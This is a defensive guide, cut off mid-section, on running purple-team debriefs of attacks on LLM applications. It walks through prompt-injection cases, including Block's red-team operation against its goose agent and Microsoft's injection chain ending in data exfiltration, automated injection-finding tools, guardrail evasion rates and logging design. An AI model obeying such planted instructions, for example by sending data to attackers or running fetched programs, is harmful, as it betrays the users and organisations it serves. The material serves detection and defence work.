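# Purple-team debriefs for attacks on LLM applications: sorting attack steps into detected, partial and missed, and ranking the detection gaps

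## What a purple-team debrief compares

A purple-team debrief is a joint review that follows an attack that a computer system's owner has authorised. The red team carries out the attack to test the system, and the blue team monitors and defends it. Together they go through the attack one step at a time, where a step is a single action by the attacker with a single observable effect. They compare what the red team did with what the blue team's monitoring recorded and reported, and mark each step as detected, partial or missed. They then turn the partial and missed steps into a ranked list of work on detection. The team colours go back to American military simulations during the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and purple is the mixture of red and blue.

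Security teams developed purple-team debriefs on conventional networks of servers, laptops and user accounts. Applications that rely on a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text by predicting what comes next, give attackers another way in, because ordinary sentences can steer the application. A debrief of such an attack has to trace those sentences through the whole application.

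### The parts of an LLM application

For example, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) opened a simulated email assistant to public attack in *LLMail-Inject*. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick it into sending an email its user didn't request.

A request to such an assistant begins with the user input, for instance "summarise my latest emails". The application adds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. A search component then finds matching emails in the mailbox and adds them as retrieved content. The model receives all of this as text and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that software act on its behalf. The test assistant had one tool, for sending email. Other applications give the model tools that query a database, edit a calendar or run commands on a computer.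 Each tool acts on an ordinary system, such as a mail server, and the harm usually happens there.

Guardrails are filters or classifiers at various points along this path that check the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried several kinds: a commercial classifier that reads the incoming text, a second LLM instructed to judge whether an email contains an attack, and a probe that compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email.

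They studied prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email, so the attacker never needs access to the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Developers can close a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands strictly apart from data. An LLM has no such internal separation because it only continues a sequence of text, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

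The danger extends beyond test assistants. Microsoft has issued a vulnerability notice for an email-based injection against its Copilot assistant. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk to LLM applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that the number of recorded incidents remains fairly low, but this is hard to interpret if many applications would not have recorded one.

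The blue team's knowledge of an attack depends on telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity. For an LLM application, these can include the model's input text and the tool calls it makes. An alert is a notice that marks activity as suspicious and reaches someone the organisation expects to act on it. A log may contain every word of an attack without anyone reading it. A guardrail may also stop an attack without alerting anyone, so a debrief records separately whether a control blocked each step and whether anyone received an alert.

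The two teams also tend to describe their work in different vocabularies. *From Promise to Peril* (2025), a study of how LLMs affect both teams, sorts red-team activities by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and blue-team activities by a security risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. A list of techniques does not correspond to a list of security controls. The debrief uses the attack step as its unit because both teams can attach their evidence to the same step.

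### Why a success rate is not enough

Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate helps someone decide whether the application is safe to release, but it doesn't measure whether the blue team would notice an attack. Defenders may detect an attack that succeeds or miss one that fails. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Defenders received an alert | Defenders received no alert |
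|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeded** | An incoming email makes an assistant send a customer list to an outside address. The transfer triggers an alert, and an analyst cuts off the assistant's access to the mail server. | Hidden text in a CV makes a recruitment assistant recommend the candidate. The recommendation looks like any other, and nobody checks it. |
| **Attack failed** | A web page contains instructions for a research assistant to run a command. A guardrail blocks the tool call, and an analyst receives an alert that identifies the page. | An email contains instructions for an assistant to delete calendar entries. The model ignores them and summarises the email as usual. |

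A success rate counts both cells of the bottom row as good results, but the right-hand cell is a problem for the blue team because the attacker is free to try again. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection before it works, and suggests that defenders could catch them earlier by responding to failed tool calls. The email challenge gives some idea of how much refining this can take. Teams that eventually got past the text classifier averaged 89 submissions before their first success, and those that got past the LLM judge averaged 506. The number varied enormously between teams, and the organisers gave feedback on every submission and did not penalise failure, so a real attacker might behave quite differently. Still, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attack, provided that it leaves a trace and someone looks at it.

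Abdelnabi and colleagues also published the counts needed to fill in the four cells for the main phase of the challenge. The attacker's email reached the model in roughly 362,000 submissions. The defences flagged about 183,000 of these, and the model called the email tool in 34,000 of the flagged cases (19%). It called the tool in 7,200 of the roughly 180,000 unflagged cases (4%). More than four in five tool calls therefore came from emails that a defence had flagged. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off, in which wording forceful enough to influence the model is also easier to recognise.

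The success rate for this phase depends on what is counted. About 3,000 submissions, under 1% of the total, evaded the defences and produced an email with the right recipient and content. Another 21,400 produced such an email but were flagged, and including them raises the rate to between 6% and 7%. Neither rate shows the largest cell in the table, the roughly 173,000 attempts that triggered no tool call and no flag.

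In these numbers, "flagged" means that an automated defence classified the email as an attack; no human analyst was monitoring the results. One of the defences, spotlighting, marks outside content so that the model will treat it as data. It flags nothing, so attempts against spotlighting alone presumably enlarge the unflagged group. The models tested, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, are also old, so their rates should not be applied to a current assistant.

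A later experiment by the same researchers separates success from detection more cleanly. They ran each detector on the same 25,323 successful submissions from the main phase, all of which had triggered the email tool. The original text classifier recognised 60.4% of them and the LLM judge 99.4%. A blue team relying on the classifier would have had no flag for about 10,000 of these attacks, compared with about 150 for a team relying on the judge.

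### The TIBER-EU procedure

The most formal existing procedure for comparing an attack with its detection comes from finance. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains a scheme for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, in which testers imitate real attackers against the live systems of banks, payment systems, insurers and similar firms. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the attack lasts at least twelve weeks. The blue team does not know about the test, and only a small control team inside the firm does. The red team logs all its actions, and the test has no pass or fail result.

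Once the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about it, and the comparison begins. The red team has four weeks to deliver its report. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the report to cover both successful and failed attack paths and techniques, and any defensive actions the testers noticed. The report must also include a timeline with enough logs and detail for the blue team to find the same events in its own records.

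The blue team then writes its own report, due no later than ten weeks after the end of active testing. For each attack step in the red team's account, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the blue team to supply:

- a list of the attack actions that it detected;
- the log entries that correspond to the step or to its detection, if there are any;
- any hunting for intruders that it did during or after the attack, and any changes it made to firewalls, detection rules or other settings;
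- a timeline that places its own actions alongside those of the red team.

Steps that nobody detected need more work than the others. The blue team has to explain why the existing controls did not take effect or how the red team got round them. The ECB suggests systematically searching all the log databases, using the red team's steps as a guide, for activity that was recorded but not noticed. It says this often happens because the system holding the record was not yet connected to monitoring, or because nobody had written a detection for that activity. A team that skipped this search could easily blame a missing alert on missing logs and spend money on the wrong fix.

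Once they have the reports, both teams hold a replay. They go through the attack along the agreed timeline and discuss what each side did at each step and what the red team could have achieved with more time. The blue team may reject the red team's findings, but it has to justify any rejection and discuss it in this meeting. The replay is the part of TIBER-EU closest to a purple-team debrief as defined here.

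The ECB uses the name "purple-team exercise" only for the step after the replay, in which the teams work through whatever the attack and the replay left open. They can do this in a tabletop discussion or by rerunning selected steps on live systems while the blue team watches its screens. The candidates for a rerun in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) include activity that never appeared in the blue team's logs, activity that was logged but not recognised as malicious, and activity that set off an alert which staff then mishandled. A debrief needs much the same distinctions to decide between partial and missed. Both the replay and the exercise must take place within ten weeks of the end of active testing, the same limit as for the blue team's report. The ECB wants the exercise to happen while both sides still remember the details.

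The ECB wrote this procedure for the defences of whole financial firms, not for LLM applications. The sample entry in its blue-team guidance is about stealing passwords on Windows networks. The order of work still suits LLM applications well enough: separate written accounts, one timeline, a joint walk-through, then a second look at whatever remains unclear. But TIBER-EU doesn't cover how to decide which parts of a model's input to log, or how to handle an attack text that works on one run and fails on the next.

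### Published debriefs of LLM applications

No published debrief of an attack on an LLM application appears to report an outcome for each step. The closest is *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, in which the financial technology company Block describes an internal operation against goose, an agent its employees use for programming and other work.

Block's red team made three attempts. It first sent employees calendar invitations with hidden instructions in the description, hoping that someone would ask goose about the day's meetings. It sent about fifty invitations a day for about five days, without success. Block attributes this to several causes, including the variety of models employees could choose, the models' unpredictability, and an update to the calendar tool. The red team then hid its instructions in a "recipe", a shareable workflow whose text goose added to its system prompt,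 and staged an online training session. Several attendees ran the recipe, but a typo in the instructions stopped the malicious program from downloading. Finally, the red team contacted the goose developers directly, posing as a user with a bug to report. A developer ran the recipe, and the malicious program, modelled on real data-stealing software, executed on the developer's laptop. Block's monitoring detected unusual behaviour, and its response team isolated the laptop.

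The last attempt belongs in the top left cell of the table because it succeeded and the defenders saw it. The first two failed, but Block does not mention whether the invitations or the training session left any record or caused any alert, so a reader cannot tell which cell of the bottom row they belong in. Even for the successful attack, Block does not identify which step the defenders detected. The candidates include the poisoned recipe, the tool call that fetched the program, and the program's behaviour once it was running. If it was the program's behaviour, conventional monitoring of the laptop may have detected a familiar kind of theft without revealing that an AI agent had started it. Both teams later worked together to trace the full sequence, from the agent's prompt to the activity on the laptop. Block concluded that it needed a better view of how agents interact with the machines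 they run on, but does not say which steps led to that conclusion.

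## Planning and recording the attack steps

Block's account of its goose operation does not identify which step its monitoring detected. To avoid this problem, a red team divides its attack into steps before it starts and decides what evidence each step should leave in the defenders' records.

### Splitting an attack chain

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that leads to a harm. Microsoft's AI red team plans its chains backwards from the harm. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise identifying possible harms from what the application can do and where people use it, then working out how an attacker could cause them. They think this is more likely to uncover realistic risks than starting from a technique.

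In one of their operations, the team first wrote prompts in a language with little training text and got the application to reveal the names of internal Python functions. The team then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, ran the script, and extracted private user data.

These parts are too large for a debrief. In the injection alone, the attacker plants the text, the text enters the model's input, and the model responds. The table shows one way to divide such a chain, with illustrative log entries.

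| Step | Action | Observable effect | Matching record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The attacker asks about internal functions in a less common language. | The answer lists function names. | Model input and output |
| A2 | The attacker adds a document with hidden instructions to a shared folder. | The document appears in the folder. | File upload log |
| A3 | The application retrieves the document to answer a user's question. | The instructions enter the model's input. | Retrieval log |
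| A4 | The model follows the instructions and asks to run a script. | The application receives a tool call. | Tool-call log |
| A5 | The application runs the script. | The script reads private data. | Database log |
| A6 | The script sends the data to an outside address. | A connection leaves the network. | Network log |

After A2, the application carries out the remaining steps without further action from the attacker. They still count as attack steps because each one gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

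It's better to split a step that covers two events in different logs, because the teams may find only one of the events and then disagree about the outcome. Some of the attacker's work, though, leaves nothing for defenders to find. In another Microsoft case, the red team put malicious instructions on an image and sent it to a model that accepts pictures. The editing happened before the image reached the model, so only the sending would count as a step.

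A chain also stops when one step fails. If the model ignores the hidden instructions at A4, the red team learns nothing about A5 or A6 unless it starts them another way. *Practical Purple Teaming* (Champion, 2025), a book about conventional networks, recommends removing these dependencies and testing each step separately. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* applies the same idea to LLM applications. Testers can put a document through the real upload process and check that a search returns it before testing how the model reacts. They can also send tool calls to the software that authorises them without involving the model. The record should show when a tester started a step by hand, because the usual conversation will be missing from the logs.

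Testing each step separately does not suit every kind of detection. Champion warns that some systems raise an alert only after several related events, and that others rate all activity after a rapid series of tests as more suspicious than usual. In 2022 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and several companies published a compromise called micro-emulation, which automates short sequences of related actions. OWASP AI Exchange similarly recommends testing an LLM with single messages and with longer conversations separately, since an attack that fails on the first turn may succeed by the tenth. A plan therefore needs some runs of the whole attack chain as well as tests of its parts.

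### The record for each run

A variant is a different way of carrying out the same step, and a run is one execution of one variant. The red team completes a record for every run:

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Step, variant and run, such as A4-V03-R07 | To distinguish repeated runs and repeat the same test after a fix |
| Start and end time | Times to the second, with the time zone | To find the run in logs that use different clocks |
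| Account | The test user, the tester's name and the machine | To separate the test from ordinary activity |
| Conversation or trace identifier | The code that the application attaches to a request and the actions that follow from it | To connect a model input with its tool calls |
| Exact input | The complete text or file, and where it entered the application | To search the logs and reproduce the run |
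| Model and configuration | Versions of the model, system prompt, tools and guardrails, with permissions and settings | To tell a change in the attack from a change in the application |
| Observed effect | What the red team saw, including refusals, blocks and partial success | To check the blue team's account |
| Expected telemetry | The log entries and alerts that the step should produce | To identify what is missing |

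Several of these fields come from conventional testing. Champion suggests recording who ran each test, the machine they used, the target, the exact commands, and the outcome as the attacker saw it. For an LLM application, the record also needs the conversation identifier and the model configuration, because the same sentence can have different effects in different conversations or under different system prompts.

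The red team should keep the original file containing each input, because attackers can hide instructions in invisible characters or white text, which a tester may lose when copying the input into a spreadsheet. With indirect injection, the application may also split a document into pieces before the model reads it. The red team's file then shows what the attacker planted, but only the application's logs can show what reached the model.

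OWASP AI Exchange advises testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. Recording these details still matters because they can change during the exercise. For example, Block partly attributed the failure of its calendar attack to a tool update.

The red team should fill in the expected telemetry before the run. Once people have seen the logs, they can easily persuade themselves that the entries they found were the ones they needed.

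Testing software can fill in part of the record automatically. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT stores the prompts it sends and the responses it receives. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains that PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or tool execution, so a team that uses it has to get evidence about A5 and A6 from other systems. PyRIT also has no catalogue of attack techniques, so the team has to add any technique labels itself.

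### Technique labels

Labels help a team compare its attack with other attacks, but they are less precise than the record. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack under five headings:

- the system under test;
- the actor that the red team imitates, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident;
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the stages of the attack, the methods, and the instructions for reproducing it;
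- the weakness that makes the attack possible;
- the impact.

In one example, a scammer sends a hidden instruction to an assistant that summarises email, and the assistant gives the user a malicious link. The attack works because LLMs often struggle to distinguish instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might lead to data theft or malware.

This scheme works well for describing a vulnerability and explaining why it matters. It has no heading for the time of a run, the conversation identifier or the expected telemetry, and it puts the whole procedure under one heading. A debrief can use Microsoft's scheme to describe the whole chain and the run record for the individual steps.

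Microsoft takes its technique labels from ATT&CK and from MITRE ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. MITRE also reproduces ATLAS definitions in D3FEND, its catalogue of defences. A1 could take the code AML.T0057, which MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Data Leakage* defines as prompting a model to reveal sensitive information. A2, A3 and A4 all belong to AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection in MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, even though each has a different log entry. A label can also have no matching step. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Crafting* covers an attacker's work to make a prompt reliable, which defenders will not see if the attacker practises on a private copy of the model.

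D3FEND can also list the digital objects, such as files or network traffic, that an attack technique involves. This would help a team decide where to look for evidence, but the entries for these three techniques list none so far. The team has to work out from its own application what telemetry to expect.

ATLAS also changes over time. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists several new techniques for attacking agents and a change of name from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A team comparing two exercises could mistake the new name for a new technique, so it should record which version of ATLAS each exercise used.

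The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications is broader still. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the 2026 categories that follow prompt injection, in order: sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unlimited resource use, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unsafe handling of model output. Many of these are risks or weaknesses, which don't happen at a particular time. Excessive agency, for instance, could explain why the application was able to run the script at A5, but an analyst cannot search for it in a log. The categories are more useful for summarising results for managers. OWASP (2026) maps them to ATLAS, so a team that records ATLAS codes can group its steps by OWASP category later.

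MITRE is also turning its catalogue into attacks that testers can repeat. MITRE (2026) describes initial scenarios for prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with scripts that let testers choose different models. MITRE plans to release the code publicly.

### What to agree before testing

Before the first run, the organisers should settle the list of steps, the expected outcome of each step and the minimum coverage.

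The expected outcome includes whether a control should block the step, which records the step should leave, and which alert should follow. It also includes how quickly the alert must arrive and in what share of runs. If the teams chose that share after the test, they could lower it to turn a poor result into a good one. In a secret test, the analysts can't help write these expectations without learning about the attack, but an engineer who knows the logs and does not handle alerts could help instead.

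Minimum coverage defines which parts of the application the red team must test, how thoroughly, and with how many inputs. OWASP AI Exchange divides an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, the underlying infrastructure, and communication between agents. For applications that search documents, it also asks testers to list the sources and access boundaries they covered.

Under its guidance, "coverage gaps are findings", so anything left out is itself a result. If an assistant reads emails, shared files and web pages but the red team has time to test only emails, the debrief should list the other two routes as untested. Otherwise a manager could see no missed steps for shared files and assume that the blue team monitors them well. An untested route is not classed as detected, partial or missed, because there is no evidence for any of these outcomes.

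The organisers should also check that logging works. More than once, Champion has worked through a set of tests and then learned that a badly configured machine had sent no logs to the monitoring system. On conventional networks, testers can check for this with an EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus products are designed to recognise. For an LLM application, they could run a similar check by sending a harmless, unique phrase through each input route and looking for it in every log that should contain it. According to OWASP AI Exchange, testers who have not checked a control under normal conditions can't tell whether it failed because of the attack or had never worked.

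### Why variety matters more than volume

The red team has to choose which variants of each step to use. Champion gives twelve ways to do one routine task on Windows networks, listing the members of the most powerful administrator group. Some only reorder or disguise the same command, while others use entirely different programs, so a rule that detects one may miss the rest.

Different programs can nevertheless make the same request. Champion describes two tools that look unrelated on the attacker's machine but query the central server through the same protocol, so a detection at the server could cover both. Similarly, in the chain above, the wording of the hidden instructions matters a great deal at A3, where a guardrail might read it, but much less at A6, where ten different injections may all produce the same outgoing connection. Variants for A6 should therefore differ in the destination,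 the amount of data or the method of transfer.

Attacks on different applications can also be more alike than they look. The computing company Lambda ran a prompt-injection competition with the University of California, Berkeley, and grouped the 1,433 winning attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that a meaningful share of them were not specific to one type of application. For example, a fake approval from a senior manager deceived an expenses assistant, and an attack that worked in the same way multiplied an industrial order by fifty.

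A large number of attacks may contain little variety. The clearest evidence comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. It compared two automated tools for finding prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it whenever an injection works. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built PISmith to test existing defences, while *PIPETTE* used the attacks from each tool to train new defences.

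They ran both tools on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and kept every injection that worked. They then used one of two methods to train each model to resist the injections. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy correct behaviour, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they tested each trained model on 40 new tasks with three attacks that were not used in training. Two of these could revise their text around 250 times per task.

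The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model. It also includes a third tool, which He and colleagues built.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working attacks found against Qwen3-4B** | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked tasks after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked tasks after supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
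| **Working attacks found against Llama-3.1-8B** | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked tasks after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Hijacked tasks after supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer against both models, but its attacks produced a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only one difference is large, at 19 tasks versus 11. The others are one or two tasks and could easily be chance.

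He et al. suspect that both tools kept reusing a few strategies. The tools' incentives for variety reward differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had already found that the tool could satisfy these incentives by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test their explanation, He and colleagues used an LLM to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into at most 32 recurring strategies. Another LLM then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully these strategies explained attacks from a separate source. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. The researchers' tool, PIPETTE, gave each successful attack an extra reward equal to one minus its score against the strategies already found, so repeating a strategy earned almost no extra reward. PIPETTE's score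 on the separate attacks reached about 0.60.

PIPETTE also collected the most attacks and produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The researchers are careful about the cause, because nobody has checked the LLM's scores against human judgement and the tools differed in more than the variety of their strategies. The 40 tasks were also a deliberately hard selection, because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

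This experiment suggests that a count of successful attacks can greatly overstate how much a test covered. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* therefore recommends asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested. The experiment measured how training affects a model's resistance and includes no data on alerts. It is not a reason for a red team to run fewer variants, because running an attack in a debrief does not retrain the application.

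A red team can group its candidate variants by how they redirect the model. Variants in one group might falsely claim that the user's task is already complete, while those in another might present the attacker's goal as an ordinary item on a task list. The team should take variants from every group before adding more from any one, and report the number of groups alongside the number of runs. Rewordings within a group are still useful for testing whether a signature depends on exact phrases.

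### How many runs a step needs

An LLM application may respond differently to the same input because the model usually chooses each word partly at random. For example, it might respond to a prompt injection with a tool call that triggers an alert in one run, then ignore the same injection in the next. OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises running each test several times and reporting how often the result occurs.

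The red team should count the runs in which the attack step took place as well as the runs that raised an alert. Suppose it tries 20 times to make an assistant send an email. The assistant sends 8 emails, and each one raises an alert. The alert rate is 8 out of 20 if measured by attempts, but 8 out of 8 if measured by emails sent. The first figure is lower only because the assistant sent no email in the other 12 attempts, so it would misrepresent how well the blue team monitors outgoing email.

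Even a correct count leaves uncertainty about the true rate, meaning the share of runs that would raise an alert if the team could repeat the test indefinitely. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which the American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. If *n* is the number of runs and *p* is the share that raised an alert, the interval runs between these two values:

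(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Over many uses, intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

If 20 runs produce no alerts, *p* is 0 and so is the lower end of the interval. The upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/23.84, which is about 16%. The result is therefore compatible with a detection that works in nearly one run out of six. The upper end is 79% after one run without an alert, 28% after ten and 4% after 100.

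If 18 of the 20 runs raise an alert, *p* is 0.9. The centre of the interval is (0.9 + 0.096)/1.192, or 83.6%, and the distance to either end is 1.96 × 0.083/1.192, or 13.7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If the teams had required alerts in at least 90% of runs, this result would just meet the standard, but it would be weak evidence that the detection is that reliable.

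A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly for results like these. For no alerts in 20 runs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the team had proved that an alert could never happen. For 18 alerts in 20 runs, it gives an upper limit of 103%.

The Wilson interval assumes that the runs are independent and share the same underlying rate. Repeating one variant 20 times can satisfy this assumption, but the result then applies only to that variant. For example, if a text filter always recognises the same half of a step's many variants, 20 runs of one variant will produce either 20 alerts or none. The intervals would be 84% to 100% or 0% to 16%, and both exclude the 50% rate across all the variants. Running 20 different variants, chosen at random, once each would give about ten alerts and an interval of roughly 30% to 70%, which is less precise but describes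 the whole step.

Most plans will combine several variants with several runs of each. Statisticians use the formula n/(1 + (m − 1)r) to estimate how many independent runs would provide the same information, where *n* is the total number of runs and *m* is the number of runs per variant. The value *r* measures how similar the results are within a variant, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. For example, ten variants with five runs each provide as much information as about 17 independent runs if *r* is 0.5, but only ten, one for each variant, if *r* is 1.

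Variants that share a strategy are not fully independent, because a detection that misses one may miss its rewordings too. A red team also can't draw a random sample of possible injections, because no complete list of them exists. An interval based on 20 hand-picked variants applies to attacks like those 20, and a real attacker may use something else.

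## Logging model inputs and tool calls

The red team's run records show what the testers sent and what they saw in return. The blue team needs records from inside the application to compare with these, but many applications log very little by default.

### What to record at each point

In the attack chain from the planning stage, a planted document (A2) reaches the model (A3) and makes it request a script (A4) that reads private data (A5) and sends the data out (A6). An employee's ordinary question could trigger this a week after the attacker planted the document.

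The table lists the log records for a request like this one, in the order the request moves through the application. Each row also gives an attack step that nobody could judge without that record. Some steps come from other attacks because this chain doesn't depend on every record.

| Record | Contents | A step that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Exact text, account and time | A user asks for the system prompt. Without the question, an answer that reveals it looks like a fault. |
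| Retrieved text and source | Document identifier, version and the passages used | A3: the planted document reaches the model. |
| Full model input | System prompt, earlier messages, retrieved passages and question, in the order sent | An attacker splits an instruction between two documents that look harmless separately. |
| Model output | Complete text, including any tool calls | A1: the answer lists internal function names. |
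| Guardrail verdict | The guardrail's name and version, what it checked, its score and the action that followed | A filter removes an injection. Without the verdict, the model appears to have ignored it. |
| Tool name | The tool that the application ran | A4: the model asks to run a script. |
| Tool arguments | The complete values passed to the tool | An assistant that often sends email sends one to the attacker. |
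| Tool result | The data returned, or the error | An assistant queries a customer database for an attacker. The query might have returned every customer or failed. |
| Identity | The account whose permissions the tool used, and the user who made the request | An assistant opens a file that the user has no right to see. |

Even when the application already logs the question and the documents, the teams need the full model input to determine whether the model resisted hidden instructions or never received them. The application may shorten a long document, drop older messages or convert a file to plain text before it calls the model.

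Each tool-call record needs both the user's name and the service account's, because many applications run every tool under a single service account. The database then logs the same account for every user. Unless the application adds the user's name, the blue team can't tell whether the assistant opened a salary file for the head of payroll or for an attacker.

Even a complete tool record leaves out part of this chain. The application makes one tool call, to run the script, and the script then reads the data and opens the outside connection without further tool calls. The record contains the script's text but not its effects, so the evidence for A5 and A6 has to come from the database and the network, much as it would on a conventional system.

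### How a trace joins the records

These records usually come from several pieces of software, so the blue team needs a way to find the ones that belong together. The most widely used method comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span, which has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. A trace is all the spans from one request.

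The application creates a random trace identifier when the request arrives. Each component writes this identifier into its own span and passes it to the next component. A span also contains its own identifier and that of the span that started it, so software can later arrange the spans as a tree.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates such a tree with a coding assistant. One span covers the agent's whole response, and under it are separate spans for each model call and each tool. The employee's request would produce something like this:

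- an agent span, from the question to the final answer
  - a retrieval span, in which the search returns the planted document (A3)
  - a model-call span, which ends with the model asking to run a script (A4)
  - a tool-execution span, during which the script reads and sends the data (A5 and A6)
  - another model-call span, in which the model writes its answer to the employee

One search for the identifier finds the whole request. Without it, the team would have to match records by time. If the application handles 600 requests a minute, a run record accurate to the second would leave about ten candidates.

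A trace normally covers only one request, though. The attacker uploaded the document a week earlier, in a different trace or in a system without traces. The document's identifier connects A2 to A3, so both the upload log and the retrieval span need to contain it. Similarly, a conversation identifier connects the steps of an attack that spreads over several messages. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should record this identifier when it is available, but developers whose application manages its own conversation history may need to add it themselves.

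The trace also breaks wherever a component fails to pass the identifier on. The script at A4 could easily connect to the database without it, and the database log would then contain an ordinary read by a service account. The team can make the application's database connection carry the identifier or, for that step only, match log entries by time and account.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for field names and contents, so that different tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the spans for model calls, retrieval and tool execution. It makes the most sensitive fields opt-in, so software leaves them out unless a developer enables them.

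| Span | Main fields without opting in | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested and model used, token counts, reason the model stopped, conversation identifier if available | System prompt, input messages, output messages, definitions of the available tools |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source, error type | Search query, list of retrieved documents |
| Tool execution | Tool name and type, call identifier, error type | Arguments, result |

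With only the middle column, a blue team could see that the application ran a script at a certain time, but not which script. For A1, it could see how much text the model produced, but not that the text included function names. If an assistant sent an email to an attacker, the record would include the email tool's name but not the address the email went to.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. Developers can instead record it directly in the spans, which suits a test environment or one whose storage meets the privacy rules. Or they can keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

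The record may be incomplete even after opting in. The retrieval span's document list is only required to contain an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so the retrieved passage may appear only in the model's input messages. The conventions also let software shorten those messages. Cutting a long document after the first few pages could remove from the record an injection that the attacker placed at the end.

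Sampling also loses data, because many organisations keep only a share of their traces to save money. If they keep a random 10%, a red team that does 20 runs should expect to have traces from about two of them, and there is a 12% chance that it will have none. OpenTelemetry recommends that software with a separate content store send content there whether or not the span is kept, which would preserve the text but might leave it without the surrounding trace. The safer choice is to turn sampling off for the parts of the application under test, provided that the team also reports what the normal sampling rate would have kept.

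In the April 2026 version, none of the three spans has a dedicated field for a guardrail's verdict or for the account whose permissions a tool used. Developers have to add both, and they may have to add whole spans too, since application code often runs tools directly and automatic recording may not cover those calls. However, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does define agent span fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, which the red team can check against the configuration in its run record.

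The conventions are not yet stable and have the official status "Development". Greptime (2026) lists recent changes to the chat history format and the provider field's name in version 1.37, details of tool calls in 1.38, and the retrieval span in 1.40. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reported that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. The project no longer maintains the old pages, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.

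Renaming a field can break a search without causing an error. The provider field used to be `gen_ai.system` and is now `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name returns nothing from newer software. OpenTelemetry also asks existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old format until a user switches it, so two parts of one application may use different names for the same field. The debrief should record which version each component used. Otherwise the team might conclude that a record is missing when it only searched for the wrong field.

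### What two hosted services log by default

Many organisations use a model or assistant that another company runs, and its default settings determine what they can see. These defaults differ greatly between Amazon Bedrock, a service through which applications call models, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's documents and email.

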